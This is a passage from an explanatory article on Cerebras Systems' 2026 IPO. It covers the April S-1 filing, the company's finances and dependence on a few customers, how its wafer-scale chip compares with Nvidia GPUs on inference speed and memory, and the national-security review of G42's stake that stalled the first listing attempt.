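# The Cerebras IPO of 2026: the April filing, the business behind it and what followed

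## What is Cerebras, and what did it file in April 2026?

Cerebras Systems, based in Sunnyvale, California, designs computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI). It builds the chips into complete machines, then sells the machines or rents out time on them. On April 17, 2026, the company publicly filed for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. It had withdrawn an earlier filing six months before. In May, Cerebras sold 30 million shares at $185 each, and they have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since.

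The filing mattered because it made public the finances of one of the few independent rivals to Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but their accounts combine the chip business with much larger ones. Cerebras does little besides AI chips, so outsiders could now see what it costs to compete with Nvidia and who the customers are.

The description of Cerebras as "independent" has since become a little less accurate. According to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026), people had pitched Cerebras for two years as one of the few companies that could challenge Nvidia. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a multiyear collaboration in which Nvidia's processors handle the user's prompt and Cerebras's machines generate the answer (NVIDIA, 2026). Cerebras is still a separate company with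 its own shareholders, but it now sells partly alongside Nvidia.

### The company and its business

Cerebras was incorporated in April 2016 and first earned revenue in 2019, according to the final prospectus for the offering (Cerebras, 2026). Some press accounts, such as BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026), give 2015 as the founding year. In a letter in the prospectus, the five founders say that 2015 was when they saw that AI would consume vast amounts of computing power. They bet that neither existing processors nor adapted versions of them would be enough. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip Nvidia sells, which were first developed for drawing images. Cerebras designed a new chip from scratch, the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE), which is the size of a dinner plate and takes up almost a whole silicon wafer. Other chipmakers cut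 a wafer into dozens of separate chips.

Cerebras delivered its first machines in 2020 and a second generation in 2022, but few people wanted them. The founders write of "a few visionary customers in supercompute and life sciences". Revenue was $24.6 million in 2022. After ChatGPT and the rush into AI that followed, it rose to $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510.0 million in 2025. The founders say the market finally caught up with them. That is probably part of the reason, but two related customers in Abu Dhabi accounted for 86% of 2025 revenue.

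AI models need computing power at two stages, training and inference. During training, engineers feed a model large amounts of data, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are good. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, which it does in small units of text called tokens. A developer trains a given model once or a few times, but inference takes computing power every time someone asks a question. Many recent models also work through a problem at length before they answer, so each question takes more computing than it used to.

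Cerebras sells machines for both stages, but its case to investors rests on inference. The company argues that demand for inference is the number of users multiplied by how often they use AI and by how much computing each use takes. It adds that speed matters most in inference, because a person is usually waiting. A programmer whose AI assistant takes a minute over each step loses concentration and may stop using it.

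Some customers buy the machines and install them in their own data centers, which brings Cerebras large, irregular payments. Others rent computing power over the internet, by the month, year or token, from Cerebras's own cloud or through a partner's. Cerebras opened its cloud service for inference in August 2024. Renting brings in steadier income, but Cerebras has to pay for machines and data center space before the customers' money arrives. Hardware still accounted for most of its revenue in 2025, bringing in $358.4 million, compared with $151.6 million from cloud and other services.

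### How a company goes public in the United States

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. It does so on a form called the S-1, which is mostly the prospectus, the document investors are meant to read before they buy.

The company can begin privately by submitting a draft, which it revises after the SEC's staff reply with questions and objections. Cerebras (2024) took this step for its first attempt on July 31, 2024. It submitted a confidential draft for its second on December 22, 2025, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026). The draft stays confidential, but news of the submission tends to get out. A day before the second submission, SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems rekindles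 IPO plans, targeting early 2026 listing* (2025) cited a Reuters report that Cerebras could submit its draft that week. The company may also meet professional investors during these months to gauge their interest. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Said to Tap Morgan Stanley for IPO Return* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Cerebras planned such meetings for March 2026.

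Next the company files the S-1 publicly. MicroVentures' *Dissecting Cerebras S-1* (2026) describes the form as a required disclosure of the company's business, finances and risks. Anyone can then read it while the SEC continues its review and the company files amendments. The SEC reviews the disclosure but does not judge whether the shares are worth buying, and the cover of the Cerebras prospectus carries the standard notice that regulators have "not approved or disapproved these securities".

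A company must wait at least 15 days after its public filing to start its roadshow, where executives and their banks pitch the shares to fund managers. Cerebras waited 17 days. By the start of the roadshow, a company gives investors a price range and the number of shares it plans to sell. The banks then collect orders, and the company can change either figure if demand is stronger or weaker than it expected.

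The sale can happen once the SEC declares the registration effective. The company and its banks agree on a single price, usually the evening before trading starts. The banks, called underwriters in this role, buy the shares from the company at a small discount and sell them to the investors who placed orders. Trading on the exchange opens the next day, and the company receives nothing from those later trades. Cerebras set its price at $185 on May 13, and the shares closed their first day of trading, May 14, at $311.07. The difference went to the investors who had received shares at the offering price.

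### What the April filing contained and what it left blank

Cerebras (2026) announced in a press release on April 17 that it had filed an S-1 and intended to list on the Nasdaq Global Select Market under the ticker CBRS. Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Barclays and UBS would lead the sale. Cerebras had chosen the same ticker in its September 2024 filing, when Citigroup and Barclays were to lead the sale. Morgan Stanley, which is listed first this time, had no role in the earlier attempt.

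The release didn't give the number of shares or a price range. Companies normally omit these at this stage, since a price set a month ahead would probably be wrong by the day of the sale. The release also included the usual warning that nobody could sell the shares or accept an offer for them until the registration took effect. Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows IPOs, estimated that the company could raise up to $2.0 billion.

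Cerebras set the terms over the following four weeks. It launched the roadshow on May 4 with initial figures (Cerebras, 2026), and the final prospectus of May 13 gives the terms of the sale.

| | April 17 | May 4 | May 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares offered | blank | 28,000,000 | 30,000,000 |
| Price per share | blank | $115 to $125 | $185 |
| Extra shares the underwriters may buy | not stated | 4,200,000 | 4,500,000 |
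| Value of the shares offered, without the extra shares | unknown | $3.2 to $3.5 billion | $5.55 billion |
| Banks named | 11 | 14 | 14 |

The final prospectus is the fullest version of the document that Cerebras filed in April. In a separate filing on May 14, Cerebras said it first filed the S-1 on April 17 and later amended it. The S-1 and the final prospectus have the same registration number, 333-295145. Many other figures depended on the share price and could not be final until it was set. For example, Cerebras expected to keep about $5.4 billion after fees and expenses, and to owe $416.1 million in tax on employees' share awards. The tax figure is the value of the 2,249,088 shares it withheld to cover the tax, at $185 each.

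Cerebras's headline results for 2025 did not change between the April filing and the final prospectus, but press reports in April gave two different profit figures. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* gave a net profit of $237.8 million, as does the final prospectus, while Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) gave $87.9 million. Both are correct. Cerebras earned $237.8 million in total and assigned $150.0 million of it to "participating securities", which are holdings, such as some preferred shares, that have a claim on profits alongside ordinary shares. The remaining $87.9 million belonged to the ordinary shareholders. The day-to-day business lost $145.9 million, and Cerebras made a profit overall only because of a large accounting gain.

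### How far to trust a prospectus

Although Cerebras wrote its prospectus to sell shares, the document is about the best evidence an outsider can get on the company's accounts and contracts. Investors who bought shares because of a serious misstatement can sue the company, its directors and the underwriters. An outside auditor examines the annual accounts, and the company has to disclose the contracts its business depends on, including unfavorable terms. Cerebras discloses, for instance, that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Cerebras's largest source of expected revenue, may end part or all of its contract if Cerebras delivers computing capacity late, a term the company would have little reason to invent.

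The filing is still a weaker source than the annual report of a long-established company. Cerebras qualified as an "emerging growth company", a legal category with lighter reporting duties, so it supplied only two years of audited accounts and no auditor's report on its internal financial controls. It also disclosed "material weaknesses" in those controls, meaning flaws that could let a significant error in the accounts go unnoticed.

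Cerebras advertises inference up to 15 times faster than leading GPU-based systems. In a note at the foot of its April press release, the company says such comparisons come from outside benchmarks or its own tests and may vary with the workload, configuration and model. The 15-fold figure is a best case, and the speedup on a buyer's own task may be much smaller.

The market forecasts are the weakest material in the filing. Cerebras cites an estimate from the research service Bloomberg Intelligence that its market will grow from $251 billion in 2025 to $672 billion in 2029, or 28% a year. The total covers all infrastructure for AI training plus Cerebras's "addressable market" within inference, so its size depends partly on a view of which customers the company could serve. Even an accurate forecast would be little help in judging Cerebras, whose 2025 revenue was about 0.2% of that year's total.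 A second estimate, from the research firm IDC, is even less useful to investors. It puts the cumulative impact of AI investments at $22.3 trillion by 2030, about 3.7% of world output. That percentage implies world output of roughly $600 trillion, so the estimate must cover several years. It also measures effects on the whole economy, and only a small part of those would reach a chipmaker as sales. Neither forecast is audited or backed by a contract.

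### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

- July 31, 2024: Cerebras submits its first confidential draft to the SEC.
- September 30, 2024: It files its first public S-1.
- October 3, 2025: It withdraws that filing, days after raising $1.1 billion from private investors at a valuation of $8.1 billion, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025).
- December 2025: It signs its supply contract with OpenAI.
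- December 22, 2025: It submits a new confidential draft.
- January 2026: It announces the OpenAI deal and values it at more than $20 billion.
- March 2026: It signs a term sheet with Amazon Web Services, which plans to install Cerebras machines in its own data centers.
- April 17, 2026: It files the new S-1 publicly.
- May 4, 2026: The roadshow begins, with a price range of $115 to $125.
- May 13, 2026: Cerebras sets the price at $185.
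- May 14, 2026: The shares begin trading on Nasdaq.
- June 23, 2026: Cerebras (2026) publishes its first results as a listed company, with quarterly revenue of $193.4 million, and puts the money raised in the IPO at $6.4 billion.
- November 11, 2026: After a record low, the shares recover to close about 45% below the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026).
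- December 1, 2026: Cerebras and Nvidia announce their collaboration. The shares, which had closed the day before about 46% below the offer price, jump by about 26% during the day, as BNN Bloomberg reported.

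## How does a chip the size of a wafer make AI answers faster?

The Nvidia collaboration splits the prompt from the answer because language models process them differently. In the first stage, called prefill, a model can process all the tokens of the prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second stage, called decode, the model has to write the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Each decode step needs much less arithmetic, but a lot of data has to move from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

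The data are mostly the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. An ordinary chip has no room to keep them beside its arithmetic circuits, so it fetches them from separate memory for every token, then fetches them all again for the next. Writing 100 words takes 100 passes through the whole model, as Cerebras explains in its prospectus. Adding arithmetic circuits would barely help, since those already there spend much of their time waiting. For a single user, the ceiling on speed is therefore roughly:

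tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their weights for each token, so only those count in the formula. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which is used in many of the speed tests, has about 120 billion weights but needs only 5.1 billion of them per token.

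### The wafer against a GPU

GPUs keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor, while Cerebras keeps them in SRAM, a faster memory built into the processor itself. SRAM takes up far more space per bit, so a typical large processor has room for only a few hundred megabytes, while a whole wafer has room for 44 gigabytes. Fitting more SRAM is the main reason for building such a big chip, and SRAM takes up about half of the wafer's area, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), a technical analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

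The prospectus compares the WSE-3 with Nvidia's B200 package, which contains two chips. It gives some of the B200's figures only as ratios, so the last two figures in the B200 column are calculated from those ratios.

| | WSE-3 | Nvidia B200 package |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 46,225 mm² | about 1,600 mm² |
| Transistors | 4 trillion | 208 billion |
| Memory on the chip itself | 44 GB | about 0.18 GB |
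| Bandwidth of the memory that holds the weights | 21 petabytes/s | about 8 terabytes/s |

The WSE-3 also has 900,000 cores, the small units that do the arithmetic. A GPU's cores are much larger, so the counts aren't comparable. Cerebras prefers to cite the bandwidth ratio, which is 2,625 to 1.

The wafer's advantage in arithmetic is much smaller than its advantage in memory bandwidth. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), but that figure assumes that most of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, Cerebras has not disclosed a figure without that assumption. Xie and colleagues calculate that it would be 15.6 petaflops. One Nvidia B300 reaches 13.5, though on less precise 4-bit numbers. A whole wafer therefore has roughly the arithmetic speed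 of one or a few recent GPUs but thousands of times the memory bandwidth, which makes it very well suited to decode and much less suited to prefill.

### A worked example

If a model has 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. One B200 package could read them about 57 times a second at 8 terabytes a second, so it could write at most about 57 tokens a second for one user. The WSE-3's 21 petabytes a second would allow 150,000 tokens a second if the weights fitted on one wafer.

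Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so the model needs at least four, the number Cerebras used for Meta's Llama 70B, according to Xie and colleagues. Each of the four holds a quarter of the model's layers, the stages of calculation that every token passes through in order. Because the wafers work one after another, adding them doesn't raise the ceiling above 150,000.

Even that ceiling is too high, because every core would have to read its memory at the same moment to reach it. Llama 70B has 80 layers, or 20 to a wafer, and for a single user only the cores that hold the current layer are working. If each layer takes up a twentieth of a wafer, the ceiling falls to about 7,500 tokens a second. The fastest speed in the prospectus for a model of this size is 2,457 tokens a second, about a third of this ceiling and less than a sixtieth of the earlier one.

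### What limits real speed instead

GPUs can exceed the 57-token limit by working in groups. Each GPU holds a slice of every layer. They all read their slices at once, then combine their results before moving on. Eight B200s have a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second, enough to read the 140 gigabytes 457 times a second. NVIDIA sells racks in which 72 GPUs share a fast network.

In this arrangement, the GPUs typically have to exchange results twice per layer, or about 160 times per token in a model with 80 layers. The eight GPUs take 2.2 thousandths of a second to read the weights. If each exchange took ten microseconds (millionths of a second), the exchanges would add another 1.6 thousandths, and the maximum speed would drop from 457 tokens a second to about 264. Davies, Crago and Sankaralingam (2025) conclude in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research arm, that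 these delays must be around one microsecond or the extra bandwidth is wasted.

A GPU also loses time starting and stopping the many small programs that make up each step. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured this on models of 7 to 8 billion weights with one user. Nvidia's L4 chip reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the H100, which has much faster memory, reached only 27%. This overhead takes up a larger share of the time when memory is faster.

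Better software can recover some of that time. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, tested TileRT, a system that runs the whole decode stage as one continuous program. On the GLM-5 family of models, eight B200s with TileRT reached 494 tokens a second for one user, against 256 for the best conventional GPU result. The memory would allow about 1,500 tokens a second for the version TileRT ran. Shan and colleagues argue that software can approach the speed limit set by a GPU's memory but can't raise it, which is the best argument for the wafer's design.

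Memory bandwidth barely limits speed on the wafer any more. *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research, reports that a model with 9 billion weights generated 2,163 tokens a second for one user on Cerebras's CS-3, the machine built around the WSE-3. That is one token every 462 microseconds. Reading the model's 18 gigabytes of weights at the full 21 petabytes a second would take less than one microsecond. Even if only a twentieth of the memory were active at a time, it would take less than 20 microseconds.

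Most of the remaining time is probably spent moving small results around the wafer and waiting for them. Each core has just 48 kilobytes of memory and can send messages only to its four immediate neighbors, as *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) describes, so a result that many cores need has to pass from one to the next. According to He and colleagues, a message to all cores takes 100 to 1,000 clock cycles. Getting a decision from the ordinary computer that controls the machine takes about 7,000. Their software, MeshRT, therefore works out in advance which cores will need which information, and lets them make decisions on the wafer.

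Cerebras's results also suggest that software matters more than bandwidth here. At the Hot Chips conference, Cerebras (2024) reported 450 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 70B on the CS-3. By April 2026 it reported 2,457 for Llama 3.3, a model of the same size, on the same generation of chip. Part of the gain may come from speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Cerebras offers to set this up for customers.

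### How Cerebras makes a wafer work as one chip

Using a whole wafer as one chip is called wafer-scale integration. Engineers had long known its advantages, but according to the prospectus, every earlier attempt to sell it had failed.

The machines that print circuits onto silicon can't print a whole wafer at once. They print one rectangle, or die, of at most 858 mm², then move along and print it again. Chipmakers normally leave narrow strips between the dies and cut along them. Cerebras and its manufacturer, TSMC, instead run wires across those strips to join the cores at the edge of each die to those on the next. A WSE-3 chip has 84 identical dies in a 12-by-7 grid.

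Defects are another problem, because every wafer has some and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. Makers of ordinary chips throw the faulty ones away or sell them as weaker models, but Cerebras can't do either because it gets only one chip per wafer. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* said the company would never get a perfect wafer for the first generation. Cerebras made the cores tiny and included spares, so that a flaw disables very little silicon and messages can be routed around it. The first generation had about 1 to 1.5% more cores than it needed. The WSE-3 has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are active.

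In *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), Cerebras says that its yields are comparable to those of ordinary chips and that 93% of its silicon is in use, a higher share than on the leading GPU. The comparison is the company's own, but Xie and colleagues also find that nearly every wafer ends up in a working machine. They report that routing the top layers of wiring around faulty cores requires a separate set of masks, the stencils for printing circuits, for each batch of wafers, a cost that Cerebras plays down.

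Powering and cooling the chip took as much invention as the silicon. A WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts, more than wires around its edge could carry to the middle. Cerebras mounts 84 power modules on the other side of the circuit board, one behind each die, and feeds the current straight through the board. The wafer and the board expand by different amounts as they warm, and across 21.5 centimeters the mismatch would crack a conventional package. A flexible connector between the two absorbs the movement. A polished copper plate with water channels presses against the wafer's other face but can slide over it.

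This design makes the machines hard to cool. According to Xie and colleagues, a CS-3 needs nearly three times as much coolant per kilowatt as Nvidia's current racks. The water has to arrive at about 21°C, while Nvidia's racks can use water as warm as 45°C, so Cerebras's data centers need large chillers.

### Is it 15 times faster?

Cerebras's advertised speedup of up to 15 times comes from a prospectus chart for Llama 3.3 70B, which shows Cerebras generating 2,457 tokens a second and the fastest of the large cloud services generating 164. The rivals' speeds come from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI services independently, while Cerebras measured its own speed on April 14, 2026. A neighboring chart for gpt-oss-120b shows Cerebras generating 1,735 tokens a second, 3.8 times the 458 generated by the fastest of four rival clouds.

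Other measurements also come out well below 15. Artificial Analysis has three pages on gpt-oss-120b. *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, from April 2026, covers the model when set to reason briefly, *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, from August, covers it when set to reason at length, and a later page times whole tasks. In a May 2025 press release, Cerebras quoted the firm's results for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* (Miller, 2026) reported the firm's result for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. The test by He and colleagues is the only one here that outsiders ran directly on the machines.

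| Date | Model | Cerebras, tokens/s for one user | Comparison, tokens/s for one user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 2,522 | 1,038 (eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs) | 2.4 |
| April 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | 2,457 (company's own figure) | 164 (fastest large cloud) | 15.0 |
| April 2026 | gpt-oss-120b, low | 1,652 | 615 (Fireworks, a GPU cloud) | 2.7 |
| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 981 | about 146 (fastest GPU provider) | 6.7 |
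| August 2026 | gpt-oss-120b, high | 1,851 | 423 (Google's cloud) | 4.4 |
| 2026 | gpt-oss-120b, MeshRT software | 1,647 (projected) | 276 (Nvidia H200 GPUs) | 6.0 |

Cerebras was the fastest in all of these comparisons, usually by a factor of two to seven. The claim of "up to" 15 times faster is accurate, but only one model reached that figure, and only against the big clouds. The figure was already a little out of date when the shares went on sale. Xie and colleagues wrote on the day of pricing that Cerebras had deprecated Llama 70B on its own cloud, possibly because it cost too much to serve.

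The ratio depends heavily on which service Cerebras is compared with. Google's entry may have run on its own chips instead of GPUs. The August ratio is 6.1 against Microsoft's Azure and 56 against CoreWeave, the slowest service on the same page. The lowest ratio in the table comes from a test in which Nvidia had tuned eight GPUs for a single user's speed, while commercial services share each GPU among many customers. The Kimi result may instead favor Cerebras. According to a footnote from the investment firm Activant Capital, Artificial Analysis ran that test on a private endpoint, where Cerebras perhaps had less traffic than on a public one.

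Cerebras has also recorded lower speeds in later, harder tests. *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model* (insideHPC, 2025) gives the company's figure of 3,000 tokens a second. A year later, Artificial Analysis measured 1,652 and 1,851 tokens a second for the same model. Artificial Analysis now uses prompts of 10,000 tokens as standard, which may explain much of the drop.

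Output speed also determines only part of the wait. In the August test, the whole request for a 500-token answer, including the model's hidden reasoning, took 1.8 seconds on Cerebras and 9.2 seconds on Azure. Cerebras was five times faster by that measure, compared with 6.1 times for output alone.

Academic tests used fewer commercial shortcuts but older hardware. *WaferLLM* (2025) ran models on the previous wafer, the WSE-2, and found up to 38.6 times the throughput of Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, with 1.7 times the energy efficiency. Because both chips are old, the result is a weak guide to how current products compare. A study by He and colleagues compared the WSE-3 with the H200, which is one generation behind the B200. Across four models, the wafers were 4.5 to 7.0 times faster for a single user. The researchers measured parts of each model and added up the times. For the two largest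 models, including gpt-oss-120b, they projected the total from tests on two wafers, because the full models would have needed six and eight.

The same study also casts doubt on the prospectus's claim that the wafer "would be the fastest at both prefill and decode". In the tests tuned for speed, the GPUs processed a single user's prompt 1.3 to 2.3 times faster than the wafers. With many users at once, the projected GPU clusters handled 9 to 22 times as many prompt tokens. Cerebras's prefill software may well be better than the researchers', but they attribute the gap to the hardware because the wafer's simple cores can do less arithmetic than Nvidia's. Cerebras plans to leave prefill to other companies' chips, which fits that explanation better than it fits the claim to be fastest.

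### Too little memory

The wafer's 44 gigabytes are a lot for SRAM, but a single GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra line has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Not all of the wafer's memory can hold the model, because every core also has to store a full copy of its program. For this reason, the 18-gigabyte model in the MeshRT test took up two wafers.

Cerebras could in principle store a model's weights outside the wafer and stream them in, as it does for training, but inference would then lose its speed advantage. *MLSYSIM* (2026) modeled a 180-billion-weight model serving one user. Five H100s would take 21.5 milliseconds per token, while a wafer fed from outside would take 300, about 14 times as long. That estimate assumes the wafer can receive 1.2 terabytes a second. Xie et al. and He et al. both give the CS-3's external link as 1.2 tera*bits* a second, or 150 gigabytes, so the wafer would actually take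 about eight times longer than estimated, or more than two seconds per token.

The wafer has a slow connection to the outside because of how its dies are joined. All 84 have to be identical, so Cerebras can't put the circuits for external connections only on the outer dies. It would have to put them on every die, and most would be useless in the middle of the wafer. A Blackwell GPU can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbors, six times as much as an entire wafer.

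The only practical way left to run a large model is to spread its layers over several wafers and pass the small intermediate results between them. He and colleagues found that these hand-offs added less than 1% to the time per token, but that share should grow with the size of the model. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, put a trip through the CS-3's network at 5 microseconds. At 2,000 tokens a second, each token takes 500 microseconds, and a model on 20 wafers would spend about 100 of those sending data between wafers.

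Long conversations make the shortage worse. As a model writes, it stores data about every earlier token in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users. On a wafer, this cache and the model's weights must share the same 44 gigabytes. As of May 2026, Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens of text at a time. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from AI coding tools, one of Cerebras's main target markets, and almost half were longer than that. These requests may not be typical of all programmers, but they suggest the limit matters in practice.

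Xie and colleagues estimate that to run DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, Cerebras would need about 20 wafers to handle texts of a million tokens and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The 40-wafer installation would cost more than $20 million. The Kimi result shows that a trillion-weight model can run fast on wafers, so the obstacle is mostly cost.

Newer chips won't solve this by themselves, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras's first wafer had 18 gigabytes, the second 40 and the third, the WSE-3, 44. The CS-4, unveiled in August 2026, runs the WSE-3 at twice the clock speed. Its bandwidth rises to 43 petabytes a second, but its memory stays at 44 gigabytes. Cerebras claims it is up to 30 times as fast as GPUs, and Xie and colleagues expect it to be about twice as fast as the CS-3 for one user. Cerebras is also exploring bonding a second wafer,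 made of memory, to the first, but nobody has yet made this work at this size.

### Speed for one user or output for many

Once a GPU has fetched the weights, it can use them for many customers at once. If 64 people are waiting, one pass through the model produces 64 tokens instead of one, with little extra memory traffic. Each person waits somewhat longer, but the GPU produces far more tokens in total. In one setup that Shan and colleagues describe, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

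GPUs produce a lot of output when they serve many users at once. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* list one B200 at 44,489 tokens a second on gpt-oss-120b when each user receives 50, a total that seems to include the prompts. Wafers gain less from serving more users because they have less room for each user's cache. Davies and colleagues conclude that chips with separate memory have a fundamental advantage in output per dollar and per watt. These researchers work for Nvidia, but *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, calling designs that rely on SRAM alone "insufficient".

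The MeshRT results are more favorable to Cerebras. The MeshRT paper compared each CS-3 with 20 H200s, which use about as much power, with both set up for maximum output. The wafers' total decode output was 1.2 to 2.3 times the GPUs' on three models and 0.58 times on the fourth. The comparison assumed that GPU output grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, which favors Nvidia. But the H200 is from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and Nvidia says its Blackwell Ultra racks produce up to 50 times more per megawatt than Hopper on some fast workloads. Even if the typical gain is a small fraction of that, current GPUs would probably have higher total output than the wafers.

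Customers pay more for Cerebras's speed. In Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, a comparison from the autumn of 2026, Cerebras finished a typical test task in 0.9 minutes and charged $0.76. Azure took 3.8 minutes and charged $0.35, while CoreWeave, the cheapest, took 11 minutes and charged about 7 cents. Cerebras has advertised 16 times the speed of the median GPU cloud on gpt-oss-120b for less than twice the cost. The autumn comparison timed whole tasks and included other specialist chips. In it, Cerebras was about 7 times faster than the median of all 15 services and cost 2.4 times as much.

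## Why did the first attempt to go public fail?

When Cerebras first filed publicly for an IPO, on September 30, 2024, its fast inference service was a month old. Most of its revenue came from selling machines to G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi that had also agreed to become a large shareholder. US officials spent the next six months reviewing that investment for national security risks, which delayed the offering. Six months after the review ended, Cerebras still had not gone public. On September 30, 2025, it announced that it had raised $1.1 billion from private investors, and three days later it withdrew the filing.

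### The 2024 filing

The cover of Cerebras' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024) dates the first confidential draft to June 17, 2024, six weeks before the company announced it. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia rival Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report from shortly before the public filing that Cerebras hoped to raise $750 million to $1 billion at a valuation of up to $8 billion. Cerebras never set a price range, so we can't know whether investors would have paid that much.

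Cerebras's revenue rose from $8.7 million in the first half of 2023 to $136.4 million in the first half of 2024, when it lost $66.6 million. But 87% of that $136.4 million came from G42, according to the *Risk Factors* section of the S-1. Investors therefore had to judge how long one foreign buyer would keep ordering and how the US government would treat that buyer.

### G42 as customer and investor

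G42 bought about 1% of Cerebras for $40 million in 2021, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*. In May 2024 it agreed to buy $1.43 billion of products and services from Cerebras, as well as 22,851,296 new shares at $14.66 each, for another $335 million.

A draft S-1 that Cerebras sent to the SEC in August 2024 shows that shares in its Series F-1 funding round were priced 47% below the $27.74 that investors had paid in late 2021. G42 was to provide about 80% of the money in the round, which would give it more than 5% of the company, according to XM's *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay*. The agreement committed Cerebras to sell shares at a fixed price, and that commitment later produced the large accounting gain behind its 2025 profit.

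G42 could get more shares by ordering more machines. If it or certain partners placed a single order of more than $500 million, on top of the $1.43 billion, G42 could spend 10% of the order's value on more shares. After an IPO, it would pay 17.5% less than the recent market price. Orders of up to $5 billion counted, so G42 could spend up to $500 million on discounted shares. The option would expire at the end of 2025 if G42 had not reached the threshold.

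Suppliers sometimes offer shares to their biggest customers, as Cerebras later did with OpenAI and Amazon. But a large order from G42 on these terms would have been weaker evidence of demand for the machines than the same order from a customer who got only the machines.

### What CFIUS reviews, and why G42 worried officials

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. The president can block a deal it reviews.

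CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. It can also review some much smaller stakes, as Mayer Brown's *Navigating Complexities for Tech General Counsels* (2024) explains. For these, the business must deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor must gain a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in important decisions beyond voting its shares. A stake of little more than 5% would not normally bring control, so the rules for smaller stakes were probably the relevant ones.

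The concern about G42 was that American technology might reach China through it. G42 had close ties with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, until Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. To get that investment cleared, G42 had to end those ties and sign a national security agreement with the US, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). Members of Congress had also objected to G42's investments in Chinese companies. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, said he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies", NBC Miami reported.

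By the time Cerebras filed, the US government had already accepted G42 as a partner for Microsoft. This was a good argument for allowing the Cerebras purchase, but not a conclusive one, because Microsoft was investing in G42, whereas G42 was buying part of an American chip designer.

### From voting to non-voting shares

Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS of the purchase. Under the terms in the August draft, G42 would get voting shares if CFIUS approved. If CFIUS had not approved by February 28, 2025, Cerebras would create non-voting shares for G42 instead, which G42 could convert into ordinary shares if approval came later.

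By September 30, when Cerebras filed the S-1 publicly, Cerebras and G42 had changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, called Class N. They amended their notice to CFIUS, argued that a purchase of non-voting shares needed no review, and asked in September to withdraw the notice. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) reported that CFIUS was still considering that request the following March.

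The companies' argument may have been weaker than it sounds. For a small stake, the rules Mayer Brown describes depend less on votes than on what else the investor gets, such as technical information. G42 was Cerebras's main customer and owned Condor Galaxy, a cloud service through which Cerebras sold computing time. CFIUS may have wanted to know how much G42 would learn about the technology, and giving up votes would not settle that.

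### Why the review held up the offering

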